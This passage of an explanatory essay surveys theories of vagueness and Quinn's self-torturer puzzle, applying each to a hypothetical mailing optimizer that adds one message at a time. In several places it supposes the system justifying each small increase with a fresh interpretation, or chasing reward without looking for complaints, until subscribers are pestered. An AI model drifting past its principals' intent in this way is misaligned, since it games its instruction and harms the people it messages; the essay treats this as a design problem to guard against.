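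An epistemicist can use the same list of sharp interpretations. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order?* notes that Williamson designed one formal framework for both epistemicism and supervaluationism. Williamson himself thinks that only one interpretation in the list is correct and that our usage has fixed which one, whereas a supervaluationist thinks that nothing favours any of the 21 over the rest.

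Fine's main argument for looking at whole sharpenings, rather than giving each statement its own value, uses a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both undecided. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, yet "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as undecided as its parts. So the status of an "and" statement depends on more than the status of the two statements it joins. Sharpenings give the right result because the blob is at most one of the two colours on each of them. For the same reason, Fine would not treat 14 sharpenings out of 21 as a degree of truth, though degree theorists might.

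### A truth without an instance

The standard objection to supervaluationism is that it counts "some step is the first bad one" as true, even though this isn't true of any particular step, because each candidate is first on only one sharpening. Normally, a claim that something exists is true only if it is true of some particular thing. If somebody in the office stole the money, for example, then there is a person of whom it is true that they stole it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry about honesty. A supervaluationist says that there is a day on which a person stops being a child, but adds, when pressed, that of course there is no sharp threshold.

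Supervaluationists reply that it is true that some step is the first bad one, but not true of any particular step that it is the first bad one. They say that a sharp boundary would require this to be true of a particular step, so they can accept that there is a first bad step without believing in a sharp boundary. Similarly, a house guest can intend to leave some day next week without intending to leave on any particular day. This comparison makes the distinction intelligible, but it does not show that truth behaves like intention, and most people would have said that it doesn't.

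Fine supports the reply by comparing vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John went to the river and not to the place where he keeps his money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", although "John went to the bank" is true on only one and "he didn't" on the other. On this account a vague word is rather like an ambiguous word with very many closely related meanings. Michael Tye objects that a sentence isn't true as it stands just because it would be true if we disambiguated it. Other defenders of supervaluationism argue that only our descriptions are vague, so there is no reason to expect the world to contain the missing step. Keefe, more pragmatically, grants that existence claims without instances are counterintuitive but accepts them because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

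Supervaluationists also have to give up the principle, which Williamson used against them, that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. If the language includes the word "definitely", they lose some ordinary forms of proof, such as proof by contradiction. Wright's point about reasonable disagreement is a problem for them too. If "17 messages are acceptable" has no truth value, neither a reviewer who asserts it nor a colleague who denies it has said anything true, although both may be using "acceptable" correctly.

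Having exactly 21 sharpenings also creates a new sharp line. If they run from 10 to 30, then 10 messages are definitely acceptable and 11 are not definitely acceptable. Fine recognises that "admissible" is itself vague. Some lists of sharpenings might run from 10 to 30, others from 9 to 32, and it may be undecided which lists are admissible. Fine's formal treatment therefore uses sets of sharpenings, sets of such sets, and so on without end. Each level postpones the sharp line, but critics doubt that postponing it indefinitely removes it.

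Supervaluationists and epistemicists agree that the mailing system's mistake was to assume that one more message never matters. They disagree about the first bad step. On the supervaluationist's account, one of the 21 increases from 10 to 31 was the first bad one, but there is no answer to which one it was, so a reviewer could not have pointed to it. The philosopher Luke Elson considers how anyone should choose in that position, and the same question arises for an optimizer.

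The two theories also have different implications for choosing a cap. If a hidden line falls at 19, a cap of 12 is safe and a cap of 25 allows some pestering, although nobody could ever show that it does. If there are only 21 equally admissible sharpenings, any cap from 10 to 30 is equally faithful to the company's instruction, but the company must then keep to the cap it chose. A system free to pick a new sharpening for each increase could defend 18 messages with one that allows 18, then 19 with one that allows 19, and so on up to 30, the most that any sharpening allows. A system that required every sharpening to allow the increase would have stopped at 10.

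## Theories on which no single step does the damage

Many people would rather say that the mailing system had no first bad step. Going from 2 messages a month to 100 was wrong, but no single increase made it wrong. Degree theorists defend a version of this view, on which each of many steps does a little of the damage. Contextualists think that the standard for "pestering" changes as a person works through the series. Some logicians accept every step of the argument but deny that chaining the steps together is valid, and a few philosophers hold that vague words apply to nothing.

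### Truth in degrees

In 1969 Joseph Goguen proposed replacing true and false with a continuous range of values, usually written as numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Baldness comes in degrees, so perhaps the truth of "John is bald" does too. Suppose any number of messages up to 10 is completely acceptable, 30 or more is completely unacceptable, and acceptability falls evenly in between. Then, between 10 and 30, n messages are acceptable to degree (30 − n)/20, which gives 0.65 for 17 messages and 0.60 for 18.

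Degree theorists also need a rule for "if", and the one they use most often comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. If A is true to degree x and B to degree y, then "if A, then B" is true to degree min(1, 1 − x + y). The conditional is completely true when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise it falls short of complete truth by the difference between x and y. So "if 17 messages are acceptable, then 18 are" is true to degree 1 − 0.65 + 0.60, or 0.95.

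Of the 98 conditionals in the mailing example, 78 are completely true, because acceptability does not change between the two numbers they mention. The other twenty, from 10 messages up to 30, are each true to degree 0.95. Hardly anyone would object to a statement that close to true, which explains why each step looks harmless. But twenty shortfalls of 0.05 add up to 1, the whole distance from complete truth to complete falsity. The even slope is only an assumption. On an uneven slope, some shortfalls would be larger than others, but they would still add up to 1.

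Where the argument goes wrong then depends on which definition of validity we use. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2021) compare several in *Tolerant reasoning*. If a valid argument must preserve complete truth, modus ponens is valid, but twenty of the premises are not completely true. If it only has to preserve near truth, say a degree of at least 0.9, all the conditionals are nearly true, but modus ponens is invalid. For example, 12 messages are acceptable to degree 0.9 and the next conditional is true to degree 0.95, but 13 messages are acceptable only to degree 0.85.

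On Edgington's definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion can never fall short of complete truth by more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. With Łukasiewicz's rule for "if", modus ponens passes this test. The whole chain passes too, but this is harmless because its premises fall short by 1 in total, which allows the conclusion to be completely false. (Edgington uses different rules for "if" and "and", and so keeps classical logic.) The definition also explains why the general premise, "One more message never matters", is dangerous. It is as true as its least true instance, 0.95, but anyone who relies on it twenty times has to count the shortfall twenty times.

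A company could use this to keep a running total of lost acceptability. If it is willing to lose at most 0.25 of complete acceptability, the system may raise the number of messages to 15 and must then stop, even though the next increase would reduce acceptability by no more than each of the previous five did. This is a start check that measures acceptability instead of messages, and finding the numbers to put into it is the hard part.

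### Closeness instead of tolerance

Nicholas Smith, who defended degrees of truth in a 2008 book, replaces the tolerance principle with a weaker one called closeness. If two cases are very similar in the respects that matter for a predicate, then the statement that the predicate applies to one must be very close in truth to the statement that it applies to the other. According to Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, Smith aims to avoid a "jolt", a place in the series where the statement is completely true of one case and completely false of the next. Any theory with a sharp line and only two truth values has a jolt. Closeness causes no paradox because, like the coffee drinker's indifference, it can hold between all neighbours in the row without holding between the two ends.

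The figure of 0.95 does not come from Smith's logic, in which "if A, then B" means "not A, or B" and is as true as the truer of those two parts. "If 17 messages are acceptable, then 18 are" is then true to degree 0.60. The lowest values are in the middle of the slope, where the conditionals from 19 to 20 and from 20 to 21 are true only to degree 0.5. Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is true to at least 0.5 whenever all its premises are above 0.5. Every classically valid argument meets this standard, including the long chain, but the two conditionals in the middle are not true enough to serve as premises. So the steps must look harmless because of closeness, not because each conditional is nearly true.

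Smith thinks closeness requires many degrees of truth. Three would not be enough, because the middle value would have to be very close to both truth and falsity, and nothing can be. Cobreros and colleagues reply that this depends on what the middle value means. If it is a separate verdict, such as "indeterminate", then two neighbouring cases somewhere require different verdicts, and a single step again makes a sharp difference. If it means that either answer is permissible, neighbours never require different answers. They compare the middle value to grey, which, as the whole range between black and white, comes as close as we like to both. This seems right, but there is still a last number for which "acceptable" is the only permissible answer.

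### Exact degrees and exact boundaries

The most common objection to degree theories is that exact degrees bring back exact boundaries. On the even slope, 10 messages are completely acceptable and 11 are less than completely acceptable, so there is still a sharp line between them. It is also hard to see what could make 17 messages acceptable to degree 0.65 rather than 0.64. People's use of the word "pestering" doesn't seem precise enough to fix one number, let alone 98.

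According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith replies that a vague word has many acceptable interpretations and nothing selects one of them as correct. One interpretation might have acceptability fall between 10 and 30 messages, another between 8 and 33. People may call a statement "simply true" if it is true on every acceptable interpretation, but Smith regards this as only a convenient way of talking. Dominic Hyde replies more modestly that the numbers are a formal device and do not measure anything real. Both replies answer the worry about 0.65 and 0.64 fairly well, but they help less with the boundaries, since someone can still ask which interpretations are acceptable, much as critics ask supervaluationists which sharpenings are admissible.

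Giving each case a single number also forces a ranking on cases that may not have one. Two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being redder. Similarly, two long messages sent at midnight may be neither more nor less of a nuisance than six short ones sent at noon.

Fine's example of a blob on the border of pink and red raises another problem. If the blob is pink to degree 0.5 and red to degree 0.5, and "and" takes the lower of the two values, then "the blob is pink and red" is half true, though it should be false. Łukasiewicz's logic has a stronger "and", whose value is the sum of the two values minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. This correctly makes "pink and red" false, but it also makes "pink and pink" false.

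### Enough coffee

Other philosophers think the degrees distract from what people do when they judge a case. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) considers someone who wants to make coffee to wake up with. If n grains of ground coffee are enough for that purpose, it seems n − 1 grains must be enough too. But if the same person has put twenty quarters on one pan of a fine balance and wants to tip it by putting coffee on the other, one grain might make the difference, and it no longer seems that n − 1 grains must be enough if n are. The words "enough for this purpose" are the same in both cases, but only the first purpose is vague. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, concludes that some of the vagueness of language comes from the vagueness of what people want.

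The rest of the theory explains how purposes affect the meaning of a word. Someone who spills a few grains while making coffee does not count and replace them, because this would take time and the drink would taste no different. The two amounts are "the same for present purposes", which Graff takes to mean that telling them apart would take more time or effort than it is worth. It can take that time or effort only when the person is actually considering both amounts as options.

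Graff analyses vague adjectives in terms of what is significant. An expensive car is one that costs significantly more than some norm, and what counts as significant depends on people's interests. If two prices are the same for present purposes, one cannot be significantly above the norm unless the other is too. When a person compares two similar cases, the comparison makes their similarity relevant, so the boundary cannot fall between them.

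Graff illustrates this with an art collector who hangs paintings with only red pigments in one room and those with only orange pigments in another. She receives a painted spectrum running from red to orange and decides to cut it in half. If she cuts without thinking and hangs each half in its room, she can truthfully say that the red is in one room and the orange in the other. But if she thinks carefully about each possible cut, the colours on either side will always look too alike to separate.

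Graff keeps bivalence, so every sorites series contains a boundary, but it "can never be where we are looking". The theory therefore belongs partly with epistemicism. It also explains why, as Baumgaertner observes, people cannot believe that the boundary falls at any particular place. On Graff's theory, they are right that it is not at the place they are examining, for as long as they are examining it.

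### How a reviewer's standard moves

Suppose a reviewer's standard makes 19 the last acceptable number of messages, and the mailing system, which is sending 19, submits a request to send 20. Once the reviewer compares the two, a single message is too small a difference to matter, so the line has to move, either up, so that both numbers are acceptable, or down, so that neither is. Moving it up is easier because the reviewer approved 19 last month. Next month the system requests 21, and the same thing happens. Each approval is correct by the standard in force when the reviewer gives it. If the reviewer had started at 40 messages and considered reducing them one at a time, the same process would have pushed the line down.

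Hans Kamp's 1981 theory explicitly gives earlier approvals a role in later judgments. It defines a context as the set of statements that people have already accepted. To judge "if 19 messages are acceptable, then 20 are", we first add "19 messages are acceptable" to the context and then consider whether 20 are acceptable in that context. Every such conditional is true, but the general premise is false because adding it to the context would make the context contradict itself. Graff shares Kamp's aim but thinks this revision of logic is too radical, since it makes a general claim false although every instance of it is true.

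The standard cannot keep moving forever, because no permissible standard makes 100 messages acceptable. On Raffman's 1994 account, a reviewer who has approved every number up to 24 and then refuses 25 undergoes something like the sudden switch between two ways of seeing an ambiguous picture. Asked again about 24, the reviewer would now refuse that too, so the reviewer never accepts 24 and rejects 25 by the same standard. Critics object that this describes a person going through the series, whereas the paradox is about the numbers themselves and does not need a judge. The objection matters less for drift, where somebody usually does approve the steps in order, but only experiments can show whether people's judgements shift in this way.

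Jason Stanley raises a linguistic objection to Scott Soames's version, which holds that a vague word works like "now". In "Jack is tired now, and Jill is too", both halves must refer to the same time. The chain "if 17 messages are acceptable, then 18 are too, and if 18 are, then 19 are" is just as persuasive as the original, but if "acceptable" behaves like "now", its standard cannot change partway through the chain. Raffman replies that vague words are not like "now", because in "that elephant is big, and so is that flea" the standard changes between the two halves.

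Graff's theory faces a harder problem if someone considers the whole row at once. If every likeness between neighbours counted, there would be nowhere to put the boundary, and 2 messages would get the same verdict as 100. Graff answers that nobody can actively consider so many pairs together, and that drawing no line at all would have too many drawbacks, so the line falls wherever the objections to it are weakest. The answer is plausible, and it gives a reason to prefer a start check. A reviewer who compares 20 messages with 19 will not find a line between them, but one who compares 20 with 2 may, because those numbers are not closely alike.

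Graff mostly leaves aside the question of whose interests decide what is significant, but the mailing example requires an answer. If the company's interests decide, then the more an extra message earns, the more reason the company has to treat it as making no difference. Subscribers have other interests, so the company's instruction should at least say that what matters is whether they feel pestered.

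Raffman's later theory, from 2014, replaces the single moving boundary with many equally permissible ranges of application for a vague word. For Americans in 2018, one range of "old" might run from 90 down to 70 and another from 90 down to 65. A speaker going down the ages has to stop using "old" before reaching 50, but may stop at any of several ages and cannot say that someone who stops at a different one is mistaken. In the mailing system, sending 19 messages need not be wrong, nor need sending 20, but going on to 100 is wrong. Opponents object that this makes truth too relative, because "63 is old" is true on some ranges and false on others even when the speaker, purpose and standard are fixed.

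### Strict and tolerant truth

The tolerance principle survives in some logics that change what counts as a valid argument. In 2008 Elia Zardini published a logic in which several valid arguments, joined end to end, can make an invalid one. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) develops a related system from an idea of Robert van Rooij, one of its four authors. In the paper's example, John draws a sharp line between the tall and the not tall people in a group. When later asked about one of them, he may adjust the line and call that person tall if they look much the same height as someone on the tall side.

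Suppose John's counterpart at the mailing company draws the line at 19, the last acceptable number, and that two numbers are similar if they differ by at most one. Every number is similar to itself. There are then three ways for a number to be acceptable:

- It is classically acceptable if it is 19 or less.
- It is strictly acceptable if every number similar to it is classically acceptable.
- It is tolerantly acceptable if at least one number similar to it is classically acceptable.

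So 18 is strictly acceptable, because 17, 18 and 19 are all on the right side of the line. Nineteen is tolerantly but not strictly acceptable, because it is similar to 20, which is on the wrong side. Twenty is tolerantly acceptable because it is similar to 19. Twenty-one is not acceptable in any of these senses.

"Not acceptable" is tolerantly true of any number that is not strictly acceptable. The borderline cases are therefore 19 and 20, which are both tolerantly acceptable and tolerantly not acceptable. A conditional is tolerantly true if its second part is tolerantly true whenever its first part is strictly true. All 98 conditionals meet this condition, because if a number is strictly acceptable, the next number is on the acceptable side of the line and so is at least tolerantly acceptable. The tolerance principle is therefore tolerantly true.

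Cobreros and colleagues call an argument valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. From "18 messages are acceptable" and "18 is similar to 19", we can infer that 19 are acceptable. If we add "19 is similar to 20", we can infer that 20 are acceptable. Adding "20 is similar to 21" does not let us infer that 21 are acceptable. We also cannot start again from "20 messages are acceptable", because it is only tolerantly true and premises must be strictly true, so inference from similarity stops after two steps.

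The higher standard for premises keeps modus ponens valid. If validity only required preserving tolerant truth, modus ponens would fail at 20 messages. "20 messages are acceptable" and "if 20 messages are acceptable, then 21 are" are both tolerantly true, but "21 messages are acceptable" is not. With the mixed standard, every classically valid argument remains valid, including the long version of the paradox with all 98 conditionals as premises. But that argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are strictly true. A conditional is strictly true only if its second part is strictly true whenever its first part is tolerantly true, and the three conditionals that lead from 18 to 21 fail this test. People can therefore assert the tolerance principle, but they cannot rely on it as a premise in a long argument.

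When only neighbouring numbers count as similar, there are just two borderline cases. If numbers up to ten apart counted as similar, the borderline cases would run from 10 to 29. The arithmetic is the same as for Williamson's margin for error, but this margin determines what people may say, whereas his limits what they can know.

An obvious objection is that the model starts from a sharp line at 19 and adds two more, at the edges of the borderline region. Cobreros and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes it definite which cases are borderline. They can say that 19 is only where one judge drew the line when forced to, and that tolerance would have held wherever the line fell. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it means that the company cannot use it to decide where the line should go.

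Michael Dummett objected that proof depends on joining steps together, so a logic that forbids this leaves nothing worth calling proof. Cobreros and colleagues answer with a formal proof system that covers all their definitions of validity. This meets the objection technically, but anyone who reasons with such a logic still has to remember how they reached each conclusion before building on it.

### Direct and inferred reasons

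Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes a further explanation from Zardini of why the chain breaks, which distinguishes two kinds of reason. A non-inferential reason supports a claim directly. If subscribers who receive 12 messages a month say they are happy with them, that is a direct reason to think 12 is acceptable. An inferential reason comes from another claim. Someone might accept 13 only because 12 is acceptable and one more makes no difference. For Zardini, a claim we have direct reasons to accept can give us an inferential reason to accept another, but a claim we accept only for inferential reasons cannot give us an inferential reason to accept a third.

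Suppose the company's direct reasons run out after 19 messages. It may then accept 20 because 20 is so like 19, but it has no reason to accept 21, even though "21 messages are acceptable" follows from "20 messages are acceptable". Asgeirsson uses a definite last case only to keep the explanation simple, and points out that direct reasons weaken gradually along the series. The point where they run out may therefore be vague.

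This distinction would make a good rule for approvals. A reviewer could record whether each approval rested on evidence about that number or only on its likeness to the previous one, and treat only the approvals with evidence as precedents. The system could then get at most one message beyond the evidence. Unlike a fixed start check, the rule would let the system go further if subscribers wanted more. But the company would have to collect the evidence carefully, because asking people who already receive 19 messages whether they would mind a twentieth would only repeat the same small comparison.

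Zardini's logic gives up more of classical logic than that of Cobreros and colleagues. Their logic allows us to infer "C" from "A", "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", as classical logic does, but Zardini's does not. This is a serious loss, because much ordinary reasoning that has nothing to do with vagueness takes this form.

Other logicians, including Hu and Misiuna, let people apply tolerance any number of times until they learn something that conflicts with the result. We reason this way about timetables. If a timetable lists no direct flight between two cities, we assume there isn't one until we hear otherwise. On this approach, a system that knows only that 2 messages are acceptable may conclude that 50 are, but it must withdraw that conclusion if it learns that 51 are not. This may suit people who already know the clear cases at both ends, but it offers little protection against an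 optimizer that is rewarded for increasing the number and has no reason to look for complaints.

### Words that apply to nothing

Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler, both writing in 1979, accepted the paradox's reasoning and concluded that there are no heaps and no bald people. Dummett had argued in 1975 that vague words for observable qualities, such as colour words, are incoherent because their rules conflict. Matti Eklund discusses such answers as the "incoherentist solution". Sorites arguments can also conclude that everything is a heap, so nobody can accept them all, and Unger and Wheeler accept only those concluding that a vague word applies to nothing. On this view, what an instruction permits depends oddly on its wording. If nothing is pestering, "do not pester anyone" permits 100 messages, but if nothing is acceptable, "send only an acceptable number" forbids even 2. Beall avoids this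 by supposing that people actually speak with sharper words, but the other theories of vagueness then become rival accounts of those words, so the question of where the system should have stopped remains.

### The theories side by side

The table applies each theory to the chain from "2 messages a month are acceptable" to "100 messages a month are acceptable".

| Theory | Is tolerance true? | Is there a first bad step? | What is wrong with the chain? |
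|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | No | Yes, but nobody can know which | One conditional is false |
| Supervaluationism | No | Yes, but it is not true of any particular step that it is the first | The conditionals are not all true, although none is false |
| Degrees of truth, with Łukasiewicz's rule | Almost, to degree 0.95 | No, twenty steps share the damage | Small shortfalls add up to 1 |
| Graff's moving boundary | Not in general, but it holds for any pair while someone compares them | Yes, but never between the two numbers being compared | The standard moves from one comparison to the next |
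| Raffman's permissible ranges | No | Each range has its own, and no range is the correct one | Every range ends before 100 |
| Strict and tolerant truth | Tolerantly, but not strictly | Only relative to a line that a judge has drawn | Short inferences are valid but do not join into a long one |
| Nihilism | Yes, because the word applies to nothing | No | The starting claim, that 2 messages are acceptable, is not true |

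## The self-torturer, who gains at every step and regrets the whole

The theories of vagueness differ on which of the mailing system's 98 increases was wrong, if any was, but they do not settle what to do when every increase brings a gain. Philosophers have mostly discussed that question through an example from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990).

### Ten million dollars and a lifetime of pain

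Quinn's self-torturer is a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he can try out as many settings as he likes. The dial then goes back to where it was, and he may leave it there or move it up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back down.

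If he moves it every week, he will have $10 million after about nineteen years. He will also be in so much pain that he would gladly give back the money to return to 0, and he can foresee this. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that even pain that is never agonizing could ruin his life, because it would never stop.

His preferences form a cycle. He prefers 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but he also prefers 0 over 1,000. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* gives an example that has nothing to do with self-interest. A government official deciding how many citizens must cut their carbon emissions would always rather burden one person fewer, but would also rather burden everybody than nobody.

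Orthodox rational choice theory requires preferences to be transitive, so that each outcome can have a utility and a rational person picks the option with the highest utility. One argument for this requirement is that people with cyclical preferences are easy to exploit. Somebody could lead the self-torturer up to setting 1,000, charge him his whole fortune to go back to 0, and then offer him the first $10,000 again. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) point out in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that an orthodox theorist would tell him to reconsider his preferences, not to keep turning the dial. Quinn objects that each of these preferences seems perfectly reasonable, and that the self-torturer needs to know what to do given the preferences he has.

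Giving up transitivity does not solve the problem. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that someone with cyclical preferences can still choose rationally by taking the option they prefer from each pair they face. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer also has a preference about the whole series. If he could pick any of the 1,001 settings, he would never pick setting 1,000, yet choosing the one he prefers from each pair leads him to it. The puzzle therefore counts against maximizing at each choice, whether or not cyclical preferences are rational.

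### Choosing in advance where to stop

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. To choose it, he can compare settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50 and 100, because comparing adjacent settings will not help. When he reaches the chosen setting, he may change his mind only if he has learned something new. The wish to go one step further does not count as new, because he knew from the beginning that he would have it.

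Suppose the self-torturer planned to stop at setting 300 and has now reached it. Setting 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more, and it is hard to see why a decision he made years ago should outweigh that. Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for work on planning, answers that the self-torturer should expect to regret changing his mind. If he abandons this plan, he has little reason to think he will keep to any other, and he will probably go all the way to 1,000.

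Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational self-torturer should expect to reach the last setting. That setting is plainly unacceptable, so he has good reason to think he will stop before it. If he plans to stop at 25 but changes his mind and stops at 26, he ends up richer and in no more pain than he can accept, and it seems harsh to call him irrational. MacIntosh's suggestion of picking a stopping point at random from a safe region has the same difficulty.

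White has a more serious objection. Imagine a self-torturer who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no rule about keeping to plans, because he had none. We could blame him for not making one, but someone else might make no plan and still stop in time, and that person would have avoided the main mistake. So planning is good practical advice, but it does not explain why going to the end is irrational.

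### Small differences in reported pain

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think that Quinn's argument is mistaken and that the standard theory can be kept. In their version, the self-torturer has a trial period in which he tries the settings in different orders. Each time, he describes the setting as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on, and at the end he receives a record of how often he used each description for each setting. He describes settings 0 and 1,000 quite differently, so the frequencies must change between some pair of neighbouring settings. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent, and the next setting "slightly painful" 96 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 4 per cent. He should then expect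 a little more pain at the higher setting, along with the extra $10,000.

Voorhoeve and Binmore develop this reply with the example of a woman called Alice. At setting 10 she has $100,000, and at any given time she has an 82 per cent chance of no discomfort and an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort. At setting 11 she has $110,000, and the chances are 81 and 19 per cent. She has to decide whether the extra $10,000 is worth a chance of slight discomfort that is one percentage point higher. If she can measure money and pain on a single scale, at least one of the thousand steps must make her worse off, because gains alone could not add up to the overall loss.

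Quinn hoped to avoid this with steps so tiny that even a comparison with some third setting would not reveal them. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise side with Quinn, show that this is impossible. Suppose that 0 feels the same as 1, and that no third setting can reveal a difference between 1 and 2. Then 0 must also feel the same as 2, and by the same reasoning the same as 3, and so on up to 1,000, which contradicts the story. Luce's coffee drinker uses this kind of comparison, detecting a small difference between two similar cups by comparing each with a less similar one.

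The puzzle also arises when each step is perceptible, because $10,000 still seems worth a barely noticeable increase in pain, however many such increases have gone before. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this judgement to a habit that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. When people compare options that differ in two ways, they tend to ignore any respect in which the options are similar. Alice ignores the difference in pain when she compares neighbouring options, but cannot ignore it when she compares 0 with 1,000. Tversky led experimental subjects into cyclic preferences by offering them a series of options whose most important quality changed only slightly from one to the next. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that rational people would revise such preferences once they saw the consequences.

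Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that any of the self-torturer's preferences is mistaken. People who make an ordinary mistake of this kind usually recognize it when somebody points it out, but people who understand the self-torturer's cycle still don't know which preference to give up. That is true, but it is weak evidence, because a preference could be mistaken even if nobody can tell which one it is. An epistemicist would say that a heap similarly has a last grain that people cannot identify.

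### The smoker's identical risks

Tenenbaum and Raffman raise the payment to $100,000 a step and make several further objections to Arntzenius and McCarthy. One is that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels at the moment, in which case the words he would use at other times do not matter to him. Another concerns the value of the money. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect each payment to be worth less to him as he gets richer, until it no longer covers the extra pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he might reach a setting he would pay to escape before that happens. This is impossible if money and pain share a single scale, because a series of gains adds up to a gain. The objection works only if, as Tenenbaum and Raffman assume, money can make up for pain only up to some vague limit.

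Their example of the smoker is more persuasive. Many people think a lifetime of smoking is not worth the disease it causes, but that the next cigarette is always worth having. Suppose cigarettes do no cumulative damage and each one carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. If that chance is 1 in 50,000 (an invented figure), the risk is about 0.04 per cent for a packet of twenty, but 99.7 per cent for a packet a day over forty years.

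Arntzenius and McCarthy can expect one of the self-torturer's steps to be the first bad bargain because the steps may differ from one another. The smoker, however, faces the same pleasure and risk with each cigarette. If the smoker's preferences are also stable, orthodox theory allows only two rational policies, smoking every cigarette or smoking none, unless the smoker is exactly indifferent. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits, to avoid too great a risk, seems perfectly sensible.

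An orthodox theorist could answer that real cigarettes are not equally enjoyable. That answer works less well for a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit to avoid being late for a meeting. The time saved and the risk may well be the same on every trip, but a person can surely speed occasionally without being committed to speeding every time.

### One offer or a thousand

If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, there is a setting at which the self-torturer should refuse the money even if he will never get another offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe. They imagine Barry, whose mild chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer might stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by less than he can notice. Many such injections would leave him in terrible pain, but the researchers want to give him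 only one, and he trusts them. Accepting seems clearly permissible.

They turn this judgement into a principle called Non-Segmentation. A self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting, but one who faces any single choice in isolation must, or at least may, take the money. Orthodox theory cannot satisfy both requirements, because it treats the value of a setting and its payment as independent of how the person got there. Under that theory, the right response to an offer must be the same whether the offer comes alone or within a series.

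The amnesiac self-torturer faces the same thousand choices, but at each one he has forgotten the others and has no reason to expect more. He reasonably believes that an accident caused his pain. He takes the money every time and ends up wishing he could give it all back, but he does not seem irrational. The ordinary self-torturer makes the same choices and does seem irrational, because he could see that they formed a series. A reviewer who applies only a step check to the mailing system is in the amnesiac's position. Each approval may be sensible given what the reviewer can see, and examining each increase more carefully will not help as long as the reviewer can't see the earlier ones.

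### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman think ordinary projects put people in this position all the time. In their main example, an author reading the newspaper on the porch one Sunday goes back to work on a book at about four o'clock, although one more article would have been more enjoyable. That article would have done no harm, but an author who kept reading whenever that seemed preferable would never finish the book.

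Buying milk on the way home differs from a vague project such as writing a book. If there are seven shops on the route, no particular one is necessary, but someone who has passed six without buying milk must stop at the seventh. An author never reaches a moment at which one more second of typing decides whether the book gets written.

Tenenbaum and Raffman call a project "generally implicated" in a choice when the person knows three things:

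- Choices of the same kind will come up several times while the project lasts.
- If the person never acts for the project in those choices, it will fail.
- No single one of those acts is necessary or sufficient for its success, or at least nobody could know that it was.

Such a project creates a requirement and a set of permissions. The requirement is the familiar one to take the necessary means to one's ends. Here that means doing enough of the relevant acts, so the requirement applies to the whole period rather than to any particular moment. The permissions allow the person to work on the project at a given moment even when another option would be better if only that moment mattered. Without these permissions, nobody could meet the requirement.

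It follows that a pattern of acts can be irrational even when no single act in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality". Paul Weirich, a decision theorist, disagrees. He thinks swimming the English Channel, for example, is rational only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. He may refuse any given offer because of the first project, but he must not refuse them all, because of the second. He is rational if he stops at a setting that satisfies both, and several settings may do equally well. If he continues to 1,000, he has been irrational, though not in any particular week. This fits Non-Segmentation, because an isolated offer does not bear on his project of avoiding pain, so he has no grounds to refuse it and should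 take the money.

People may ask how the self-torturer will know when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people manage this every day. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to look at websites usually returns to it in time, without any method for choosing the exact second. They also accept that there may be no procedure that tells a person with vague projects what to do in every situation. *Precis of rational powers in action* describes Tenenbaum's book, which builds a general theory of rationality around vague ends. A blog post about the book, *Rational powers in action III*, argues for this combination of permissions and a requirement to use some of them. Vague ends don't need a stricter rule, and they would be impossible to pursue under a looser one.

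Under the theory, an agent needs more than a good score for each act. It has to know that the choice will recur, remember its past choices, and have an aim that covers the whole period. It must also sometimes pass over the option that scores higher at the moment. Adjusting the scores does not achieve this. Suppose each extra message is worth 1 to the company and the system subtracts a fixed penalty for annoyance. If the penalty is 0.9, it will send 100 messages, and if the penalty is 1.1, it will never send more than 2. This puts the system in the position of the orthodox smoker, who must smoke every cigarette or none. A penalty that grows with the total would stop it in between, but someone would have to decide how fast the penalty grows, which amounts to deciding where the system should stop.

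### Judging a step by the whole series

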